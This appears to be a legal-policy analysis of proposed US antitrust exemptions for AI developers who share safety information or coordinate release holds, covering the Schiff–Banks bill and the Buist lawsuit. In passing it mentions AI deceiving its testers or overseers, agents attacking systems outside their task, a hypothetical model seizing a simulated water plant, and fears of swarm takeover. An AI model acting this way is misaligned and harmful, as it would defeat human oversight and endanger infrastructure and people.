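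By May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, which develops legislative proposals, had drafted a bill adapting the exemption to AI. Its Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which Felstead quotes, would have let companies exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" under the exemption if they were trying to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still have asked a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, but the companies would not have owed damages for past conduct. The institute later advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, which reached Congress in July 2026.

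This draft would have given developers more protection for incident reports and joint testing than any of the three older statutes, and it would have done so immediately. It less clearly covered a release hold, because a promise not to sell a model is not information, and a judge might not consider it assistance either.

The comparison with cybersecurity is also limited because AI safety information can be more commercially sensitive than threat data. The agencies became less concerned about sharing threat data in 2014, partly because it is technical and unlike the prices and business plans that cartels exchange. Brookings says the same of AI safety information, and this is true of many reports. But AI developers compete on what their models can do, whereas banks don't sell descriptions of malware, and a frank account of a model's dangerous abilities will often reveal how good the model is.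 An exemption for AI would need tighter rules on who may see the information and what else they may use it for.

As of December 5, 2026, the 2015 act is in force only until December 11. It has already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, as reported in DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

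If the act lapses again, exchanges that companies made before the lapse stay protected, but new ones do not. A developer that built its incident reporting around a similar exemption would have to be ready to stop reporting on the day the exemption expired. The NCRPA, the SDOAA and section 708 have no expiry date.

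## July 2026: The Schiff–Banks bill compared with the older statutes

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would protect AI developers when they share information about serious risks. The bill would also protect developers that agree to delay or limit an AI model. None of the three older statutes expressly protects such agreements.

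The sponsors said little about delays. A press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), is mostly about foreign labs that copy American models through distillation and describes the protection for delays in one bullet point. Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presented the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage.

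### The six covered risks

Companies can use the bill only to deal with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The term means the potential for AI to do at least one of the following:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity one of them controls, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security
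- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or on national public health or safety
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to oversee, contain or shut it down, for instance because the system deceives them
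- improve itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The oversight item in the bill's list of covered risks fills a gap in the 2015 cybersecurity exemption, which probably doesn't cover a report that a model deceived its testers. Self-improvement is not a covered risk by itself, so developers that wanted to slow down automated AI research would have to connect it to a substantial risk of a harm on the list, such as a loss of control. The bill does not define "substantial", so they could not be sure how much evidence a court would require.

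The bill also has no threshold for a model's size or ability. Its official title refers to "frontier model risks", but its provisions apply to artificial intelligence as a 2018 defense law defines it, which includes much simpler systems. The bill's list of harms limits its scope instead, and that list leaves out fraud and discrimination. The bill would also give no defense to four developers who held back a chatbot because it encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves.

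### Sharing information and assistance

The sharing provision lets two or more "non-Federal entities" exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. They must act in good faith and only to deal with the risk, which includes identifying, testing, investigating and mitigating it. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers or computing power for a test. The companies don't need a contract and don't have to notify anyone, so a researcher who finds a flaw could call a counterpart at a competitor the same day.

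The Schiff–Banks bill takes its definition of a non-federal entity from the 2015 cybersecurity act. The definition covers companies, nonprofits and state and local governments, but not foreign powers. An independent evaluator or a hospital group could therefore take part on the same terms as a developer.

The consortium's incident reports and joint tests would fit the sharing provision well. A common test standard is less certain to fit, because agreeing on a standard involves more than exchanging information. The members could still share all the information they needed to write one.

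Sharing under this provision may not include price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The rule on costs is stricter than the NCRPA's, which allows competitors to exchange cost figures that their venture reasonably requires. A developer should still be able to warn the others that anyone can remove a model's safeguards for $300 of computing, because that is the cost of an attack, not of a product. Reporting what the developer spent to retrain the model is riskier, even if the others need the figure to plan their own repairs.

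### Delaying or limiting AI

The hold provision covers agreements whose exclusive purpose is to reduce covered risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. This is much broader than a release hold and would cover coordinated pausing, in which developers also stop training similar models.

Agreements to limit testing can belong in a safety bill because some tests are dangerous, such as letting a model try to copy itself onto other computers. But competitors could also agree to test less because tests are expensive and reveal problems with their models. Such an agreement would resemble what the government alleged against the carmakers, and the only obstacle for the developers would be having to prove their purpose.

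Before a delay or limit begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice detailing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply, so they could start the restriction the same day. Under section 708, by contrast, approval takes months.

The bill also sets no maximum length for a hold. It doesn't require a failed test, an outside reviewer or a report when the hold ends. Felstead wanted Congress to permit such restrictions only through a time-limited, reviewable process, but the bill requires neither feature. Unlike the NCRPA, it doesn't specify whether one company can give notice for all the members, so a careful lawyer would have every member sign.

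#### Boycotts and market allocation

The ban on boycotts and market allocation applies only to the sharing provision. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization under "What Stays Illegal" without mentioning this limit.

Part of the difference is unavoidable. A joint refusal to release a model can itself be a boycott, so a ban on boycotts might cancel the protection for holds. Price fixing would stay illegal anyway, because a price is not a delay or a limit on AI. The lack of a ban on market allocation is harder to explain. Suppose the four developers plan a cautious release in which one company's model goes only to banks at first and another's only to hospitals. This plan limits deployment but also divides up customers. Under the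 bill, the developers could defend that division if they proved that its only real purpose was to reduce a covered risk.

The hold provision also extends to models made by companies outside the consortium. Members that run cloud services could agree not to host a fifth company's model because they thought it would help someone build a biological weapon. They might be right about the danger, but they would still have cut a competitor off from its customers. The fifth company could sue, and the case would again depend on the members' purpose.

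### The exclusive-purpose test

"Exclusive" is a little less strict than it sounds, because an action qualifies if "not more than an insubstantial part" of it serves other purposes. Tax law uses almost the same test for charities. The Supreme Court applied a strict version of it in 1945, when it denied a tax exemption to a Better Business Bureau and held that a single substantial non-exempt purpose disqualifies an organization, however many proper purposes it has. If judges applied that rule here, a hold with one substantial commercial purpose would lose its protection even if it prevented a cyberattack.

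If 2 pages of a shared 40-page incident report discuss launch plans, a judge can see roughly how much of the report is improper. A hold is harder to divide because companies usually act for several reasons at once. A developer might hold back a model to prevent an attack on a water plant, to avoid lawsuits if one happened, and to keep its customers from leaving for a rival in the meantime.

The last of these reasons is a serious problem for the hold provision. A developer wants an agreement mainly because it would lose customers if it shelved its model alone. A plaintiff could therefore argue that every joint hold has a substantial commercial purpose. The developers could answer convincingly that the promise not to take one another's customers is only the means of getting everyone to stop, which reduces the risk. A court should accept that answer, because Congress would be unlikely to pass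 a provision for joint holds that no joint hold could satisfy, but the text does not settle the point.

#### Internal controls

A company that receives information or assistance must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For example, a developer might restrict a competitor's test results to its security team and log who reads them.

These conditions apply to the recipient, so a company that sends a report does not lose its protection if a competitor misuses the report. Under a literal reading, a recipient that breaks the conditions loses the benefit of both provisions. If its product team studied one incident report for ideas, for example, a plaintiff could argue that the company had also lost its defense for a hold based on that report.

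### The burden of proof and the cost of failure

The bill calls both provisions exemptions, but they work as affirmative defenses. In any antitrust case, the company has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Since proof of purpose depends on what people wrote and said at the time, few companies could get a case dismissed before the plaintiff had read their internal messages.

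The bill makes it much easier to start a hold than section 708 does. But a hold may be harder to defend in court under the bill, because section 708 makes the other side prove an improper purpose.

A company that fails to prove its defense appears to face ordinary antitrust liability. The bill preserves private suits over any violation it does not exempt, and it neither guarantees the rule of reason nor limits damages to the actual loss. The members would owe treble damages and legal fees, and any one of them might have to pay the whole amount. They could reduce this risk for joint testing by also notifying the agencies under the NCRPA, because the bill does not change that act. Notification would not help with a hold that fails to qualify for the bill's defense, because the NCRPA excludes holds.

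The defense covers only antitrust claims. If a developer promised a customer a model by April 1 and a hold prevented delivery, the customer could still sue for breach of contract. Section 708 has a separate defense for some breaches of contract, but this bill does not.

### Confidential notices

The bill bars the Justice Department from releasing a hold notice to the public and exempts the notice from the Freedom of Information Act. This secrecy protects developers and everyone else when a notice describes a flaw that attackers could use. But customers might never learn why a model was late, or that four competitors had agreed to delay it. Under the NCRPA, by contrast, the government publishes a notice of each venture that files.

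The bill also requires that information in a notice be "used solely" for the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. That seems to prevent the antitrust division from using a notice to start a criminal case. It might also prevent the division from passing a warning to the officials who protect power stations, although the developers could warn them directly.

Read literally, the restriction would stop the developers from showing a judge their own notice in a private suit, where they need it to prove that they gave notice. A court would almost certainly read it as limiting only the government. Plaintiffs could then probably demand the developers' copies in discovery, since a rule against releasing government records does not normally protect a company's own files.

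### The Attorney General's injunction

The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The defense fails against that request if the companies cannot prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their actions are "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in covered risks, whatever their purpose.

A hold could increase overall risk if, for example, the withheld model was also the best tool for finding flaws in hospital software. The Attorney General could then have a court stop the hold. The bill removes members' protection only against that injunction, so members that had acted properly would not owe damages for the days before the court's order.

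Harm to customers does not count in this test. If the developers prove their good faith and purpose, the Attorney General cannot stop a hold, even one that reduces a covered risk very slightly and costs businesses billions of dollars. The finding under section 708 is very different, because it requires the Attorney General to reject an agreement if a less anticompetitive alternative would achieve its purpose.

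Earlier versions gave the government more power. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed one for the House defense bill on June 18 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks proposed another for the Senate defense bill, and the Congressional Record printed it on July 13. Under both, companies would have lost their exemption if the Attorney General determined that they were not acting in good faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Neither version required the Attorney General to prove this to a judge first or limited the effect to injunctions. An Attorney General who disliked a hold might have exposed the companies taking part to treble damages just by making that determination.

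The sponsors made other changes before July 23:

| | Latta amendment, June 18 | Schiff–Banks amendment, July 13 | Schiff–Banks bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hold provision protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay or limit | The same | Coordinating or making agreements to delay or limit AI |
| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the antitrust division |
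| Who can remove protection | Attorney General or FTC, by a determination | Attorney General, by a determination | A court, if the defense fails; for injunctions only, also if the Attorney General shows an overall increase in risk |
| Distillation named in the foreign-threat item | No | No | Yes |
| Harm to economic security counts for infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

The change in the first row matters most for a consortium. The amendments protected discussion of a hold but did not clearly protect the hold itself, whereas the bill covers an agreement to hold.

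### State law and duration

The bill's defense extends to state antitrust law through the definition of "antitrust laws" in the 2015 cybersecurity act, which includes state laws only so far as they are consistent with the federal ones. A state attorney general could argue that a stricter state law is inconsistent, so developers would have no defense against it. The bill addresses this argument by specifying that laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". Many state laws let consumers recover damages even if they bought through a reseller, which federal law generally does not allow. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that such laws do not conflict with federal antitrust law, so the defense should work against most state claims. Neither of the earlier amendments contained the rule on consistency.

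The bill has no expiry date, but the 2015 act that supplies two of its main definitions expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. Courts usually treat a reference to a specific section of another law as adopting that section's wording at the time the reference was enacted, so a lapse after the bill passes should not matter. If the 2015 act had already lapsed when Congress passed the bill, Congress would be wise to write the definitions out in full.

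### How the bill differs from the older statutes

The table compares the bill with the three statutes. The standards column describes protection for the standards body itself.

| | Schiff–Banks bill | NCRPA | SDOAA | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Sharing information or assistance about six AI security risks; agreements to delay or limit AI to reduce them | Joint research, testing and production, with eight exclusions | Writing, interpreting and testing against voluntary consensus standards | Developing and carrying out an agreement that helps provide for national defense |
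| Relief | Defense to antitrust liability, with an exception for some injunctions | Rule of reason; single damages after notification; fees for defeating a baseless suit | The same three benefits | Defense to civil and criminal antitrust liability; a narrower contract defense in emergencies |
| Who is protected | Any non-federal entity that meets the conditions | Members of the venture | The standards body, but not the companies with a stake in the standard | Participants that complied |
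| Prior approval | None | None | None | Sponsor and Attorney General |
| Public notice | None; hold notices are confidential | Federal Register notice after notification | Federal Register notice after notification | Federal Register notices of rules, meetings and the Attorney General's finding |
| Supervision | None | None | None | Officials attend meetings and actively supervise |
| Burden of proof | Defendant proves good faith and exclusive purpose | Not assigned in the text | Unsettled; the Justice Department would put it on the standards body | Defendant proves compliance; the other side proves a purpose of violating antitrust law |
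| Release holds | Covered, with notice beforehand | Excluded | No protection for the developers' agreement | Possible if the government starts and supervises the agreement |
| Duration | No expiry; no limit on the length of a hold | No expiry | No expiry | No expiry for the section; agreements last up to five years and are renewable |

The Schiff–Banks bill would give developers a full defense like section 708's, the strongest kind of relief in the table. Its conditions are nearly the least demanding, with a procedure almost as light as the NCRPA's. The bill relies on a later lawsuit to catch abuse, which is a weak safeguard for holds in particular because the people a hold harms may not know that it exists.

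### A 60-day hold in court

Suppose Congress has passed the bill and the four developers test one member's unreleased model on March 1. The model takes control of a simulated water treatment plant. The developers agree not to release that model, or any other that performs as well on the same test, for 60 days while utilities install a fix. On March 3 all four sign a notice to the antitrust division describing the flaw, the models covered and the 60-day hold. The hold starts on March 4.

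A subscriber later learns of the hold and sues on behalf of 5 million customers. The new model would have lowered the price of the older ones, and the jury finds that each customer overpaid by $5 a month. Over two months the loss is $50 million, which is trebled to $150 million, plus fees. The agreement is easy to prove because the developers' main defense requires them to admit it.

To escape liability, the developers have to establish several things:

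- **A covered risk.** The test result shows a potential to disrupt critical infrastructure and probably to help with a cyberattack.
- **Proper notice.** It reached the antitrust division before March 4 and described both the specific flaw and the scope of the hold.
- **Good faith and exclusive purpose.** The hold covered only models with the same ability, and the engineers chose 60 days because that was how long the utilities needed.
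- **Proper handling of shared information.** Each company used the test results only for security and had controls to keep them from its sales and product teams. The bill does not expressly assign the burden on this point, but a careful defendant would prepare to carry it.

They do not have to prove that an attack would have happened, that the hold prevented one, or that its benefits exceeded the $50 million. They also do not have to show that a shorter hold would have failed, though a hold that lasted much longer than the repair would look suspicious. If they prove their case, the subscribers recover nothing.

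#### A member that gains from the hold

Suppose one member's competing model was seven weeks behind schedule, and the hold kept its rivals from launching first. That benefit alone should not defeat the member's defense, because the defense depends on purpose, not effect, under the bill, and almost any hold will help whichever company is furthest behind.

The result changes if the subscriber's lawyers find a message in which that company's head of sales told its negotiator to insist on 60 days because its own model would be ready by then. The engineers had recommended 30. Half the hold now appears to serve a commercial purpose, and half is too large a share to be insubstantial. The company would probably lose its defense for the entire agreement, though it might argue that it should pay only for the second month.

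The outcome for the other three is less clear. Each company has to prove that "the entity's actions" were proper, which suggests that the judge should consider each company separately. Three developers that sincerely believed the utilities needed 60 days could then keep their defense, and the fourth would owe the full $150 million alone. But the hold provision protects agreements made for an exclusive purpose, and a plaintiff would argue that a single agreement cannot have an exclusive purpose for three of its members and not for the fourth. If the court accepted that argument, all four would be liable, and the subscribers could collect the full amount from the richest, even if it had known nothing about the message.

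Congress could avoid this result by stating that a company keeps its defense unless it knew of another member's improper purpose. Until Congress does so, a developer invited to join a hold would have good reason to ask for a written technical justification for each day it lasts.

Extending a hold is a separate risk. If the fix is late and the four agree by telephone to wait another 30 days, the extra month falls outside the scope of their notice. Without a new notice before day 61, they have no defense for that month, even if their motives are good. At the same overcharge, that month would cost them $75 million after trebling.

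### From the defense bill to separate bills

The sponsors first tried to put the exemption into the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. Latta's amendment went to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the full House may debate. The Schiff–Banks measure was proposed amendment 6561 to the Senate's defense bill, S. 4784. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which here means that it was still pending and senators could call it up later.

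Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill on July 14 over the Iran war, a dispute unrelated to AI (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version on July 22 by only 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the same war (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

The next day the sponsors introduced the exemption as separate bills in both chambers. The U.S. Senate version is S. 5105, and the U.S. House of Representatives version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is H.R. 9914. Latta introduced the House bill with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and seven other members. Its nine sponsors are six Republicans and three Democrats, so the idea does not divide the parties the way the defense bill did.

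The attempt to add an exemption to the defense bill came closer to success than the public record suggests. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. That probably refers to an informal agreement to include the text, since the full Senate had not voted on the amendment. The word "sought" in the headline implies that the agreement did not hold.

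The Senate seems not to have passed its defense bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited S. 4784. As of December 5, 2026, the two chambers do not appear to have published a final compromise, so it could in principle still include an exemption.

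The separate bills, H.R. 9914 and S. 5105, were referred to the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, and neither committee appears to have held a vote since. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, showed no further action on H.R. 9914 by late August. If this Congress does not pass the bills before it ends on January 3, 2027, they will die and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

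## September to December 2026: The dispute over whether AI developers should get an exemption

An antitrust exemption drew far more attention in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly asked for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

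His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators raises no problem under section 1, because the company acted alone and section 1 covers only agreements. Coordination among developers could raise one, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of it "are legally challenging, and will require government support". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

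A narrow waiver for conversations wouldn't cover everything in the plan. It could protect developers that compare test results or report incidents to one another. Limits on the rate of progress would need much stronger protection, because developers would be making promises about their products. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training, but customers can lose from an agreement to improve products more slowly, as they can from an agreement to sell fewer of them.

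He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is an honest account of why a developer wants an agreement instead of slowing down alone, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it as an admission that the agreement protects its members from competition.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied two days after the essay that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The two chief executives may not have disagreed much about the law. Joint testing and incident reports are probably legal without a waiver, so OpenAI could reasonably proceed with them. Proceeding was a serious risk if the work included talks about how fast to release new models.

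### How officials responded

On September 15, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. He objected to companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that combining them with an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious".

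He argues that regulation keeps new competitors out while an exemption lets existing ones stop competing with each other. This describes Amodei's plan fairly, since the essay also calls for governments to make other frontier developers accept embedded evaluators. The objection is weaker against an exemption that covers only incident reports and joint tests, especially if startups can use it on the same terms.

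The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Amodei, by contrast, described a narrow waiver. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a waiver can cover only a few subjects and still allow a very large restriction on competition.

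A senior US official left more room for cooperation, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The Justice Department's antitrust division had been less receptive under Gail Slater, who rejected a national security exemption for AI firms. The European Union's antitrust chief presented competition as a way to reduce the risks of AI, whereas Amodei thinks commercial competition can make them worse.

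They may be talking about different effects of competition. If customers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, competition gives developers a reason to make safer models. Unless courts or regulators make developers pay for the harm, competition gives them much less reason to protect people who are not their customers, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with a model.

Republicans in Congress disagreed about the request. Two Republican senators discussed exemptions on the same day as Ferguson, and *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) presented their remarks as a rebuke to the companies. But Senator Banks and Representative Latta, also Republicans, were already sponsoring the Schiff–Banks bill. The bill protects agreements to slow AI development as well as conversations about safety, so it goes further than the narrow waiver Amodei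 described.

The White House preferred a voluntary pledge. President Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies on September 29, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also continued to oppose federal AI legislation, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Trump's position matters for the waiver because a President cannot exempt companies from the Sherman Act by himself. He can start a section 708 agreement or sign an exemption that Congress has passed.

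### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the four companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

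The plaintiffs claim they were injured because slower progress makes a subscription less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to the companies doing privately what the companies had asked the government to arrange or permit, but say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

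The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes. It says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan explains, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They also use the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as evidence of intent.

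#### Likely defenses

The defendants' best argument is that they never made an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to include facts that plausibly suggest one. Amodei wrote that coordination should happen and would need the government's help. The essay does not set a release date, a maximum rate of improvement or a penalty for going faster. A judge might conclude that the companies shared an opinion about AI but had not yet agreed to do anything.

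The plaintiffs can respond by citing the 1939 case about film distributors, because everyone in the AI industry knew about the invitation published on the internet. But the film distributors had changed their contracts as their invitation asked, and the plaintiffs would have to show a similar change in how the AI companies develop their models.

A collusion case is hard to win with public statements alone, as a lawsuit over airline baggage fees shows. Passengers accused Delta and AirTran of using calls with investors to coordinate a fee for the first checked bag, which both airlines introduced in late 2008. A judge let the case go forward in 2010, but the airlines won in 2017 without a trial. A slowdown in AI development is harder to see than a new fee, because nobody knows how good the next model would otherwise have been.

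The evidence also differs by defendant. Lehane's statement is the most useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms direct contact among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though it doesn't show that they discussed the pace of development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company SpaceX, responded favorably to Amodei's essay. Approval of a competitor's essay is much weaker evidence than direct contact.

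The companies will probably also argue that antitrust law protects their right to petition the government, which it does even when competitors lobby together for a law that would hurt their rivals. The plaintiffs have tried to avoid this defense by accepting the lobbying and attacking only the private coordination, but they still want to use the waiver request as evidence of what the companies knew. The Supreme Court has allowed judges to admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose of other conduct if its value as evidence outweighs the prejudice it might cause.

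Stan notes that the complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. If the concerns are real, each company had its own reason to be more careful after the incident with OpenAI's agents, which makes an agreement less likely. But if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, *Professional Engineers* bars the companies from defending it by showing that the danger was real.

Damages would be difficult to calculate. Suppose a slowdown made the service worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers for three months. Their loss would be $30 million, or $90 million after trebling. To prove the $1 loss, an expert would have to estimate the value of models that nobody built. The request for an injunction avoids some of this difficulty, since the plaintiffs would need to show only a threatened injury.

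The suit was still at an early stage on October 3, when Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent other subscribers. As of early December, the court appears not to have ruled on whether the case can proceed.

#### What the three statutes could have done

None of the three statutes would have protected the alleged agreement to slow down. The NCRPA could have helped somewhat with the safety work that OpenAI confirmed, if the companies had set it up in time.

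| Statute | Joint safety work before the suit | Alleged agreement to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| NCRPA | Rule of reason if the companies had a contract for joint research; single damages only if a notification took effect before September 18 | Excluded |
| SDOAA | No protection, because the companies are not a standards body | No protection |
| Section 708 | No protection, because the government did not start the work | No protection, for the same reason |

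The timing would have been tight even for well-organized companies. A notification can take 30 days to become effective, and Lehane described work that had begun only several weeks earlier. Companies that expect controversy should file as soon as they sign rather than wait the 90 days the act allows.

The complaint emphasizes that no agency compelled the companies' conduct and that Congress has enacted no exemption. A waiver granted now would protect the defendants from claims over the alleged agreement only if Congress applied it to past conduct and pending cases.

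### The Joint Commitment and Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the meeting on September 29. Duball describes a four-point plan in which companies monitor their models' abilities and behavior, give oversight staff enough power, use independent evaluators, and have an independent committee of the board review progress. The plan had no enforcement mechanism, but Trump called it "morally binding".

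The Joint Commitment gives the signatories no antitrust protection because it did not go through the procedure in section 708, and the White House's involvement does not replace that procedure. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials who "winked at" a program could not confer immunity, because Congress had provided a formal way to get approval and the companies had not used it.

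The signatories probably don't need much protection for what they promised, because internal controls and outside audits leave each company free to decide what to release and when. A problem would arise if they used the Joint Commitment to discuss schedules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters after the meeting that developers were "moving together as one". That wording is unhelpful to companies accused of conspiring, but Huang was talking about safety and innovation in general, and Nvidia is not a defendant.

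Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the pledge. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan and Ferguson disagree about regulation, but neither trusts the largest developers to supervise one another.

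On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unlike the waiver, it reportedly does not include an antitrust exemption. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic has promised to rewrite, but it would leave the Sherman Act, a federal law, in force.

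In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Whether developers needed an exemption would depend on how Congress wrote the last two. If Congress or an agency set the limits, developers would only be obeying them, like the Berkeley landlords in *Fisher*. If the law required developers to agree on a suitable pace among themselves, they would need an exemption for both the negotiations and the result.

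The same essay lists steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily and alone. Acting alone is legally the safest way for a developer to follow its own advice, but rivals can ignore the example, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

### The case against an exemption

Critics worry most that an exemption would protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf, who accepts that commercial races can make AI more dangerous, asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Investors would presumably pay more for shares in a leading company if its rivals had agreed to slow down.

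How much a slowdown helps the leader depends on the kind of limit. If one developer is six months ahead and everyone agrees to improve at half the usual rate, the gap in ability stays the same but takes a follower twice as long to close. A ceiling on ability would instead make the leader stop there while the others catch up. Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, which are better for a leader than a ceiling. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, so his motives may well be sincere. Congress would still have to write a law that worked when a less sincere company used it.

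Another objection is that competitors have repeatedly cited safety to justify restrictions that served their own interests, as McDonnell & Miller did against Hydrolevel and the engineers did in *Professional Engineers*. Studies also suggest that some research ventures helped their members collude. A safety pretext may be harder to detect in AI, because few outsiders can judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

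A further practical objection is that Congress would be writing rules for a technology that keeps changing. A list of covered risks can omit one that emerges later, and a threshold based on computing power can become meaningless when developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Congress could reduce this problem with an expiry date, but the lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity act show that companies can lose their legal protection when Congress doesn't renew a law in time.

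### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that the legal risk stops companies from cooperating in ways that would benefit everyone. The best direct evidence is still the testimony of Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who said its members had not discussed how to counter distillation. The *Buist* suit adds some support, because it gives general counsels a reason to be cautious. The subscribers sued within days of Altman's and Lehane's statements, without any internal documents, and the defendants will pay legal fees even if the judge dismisses the case.

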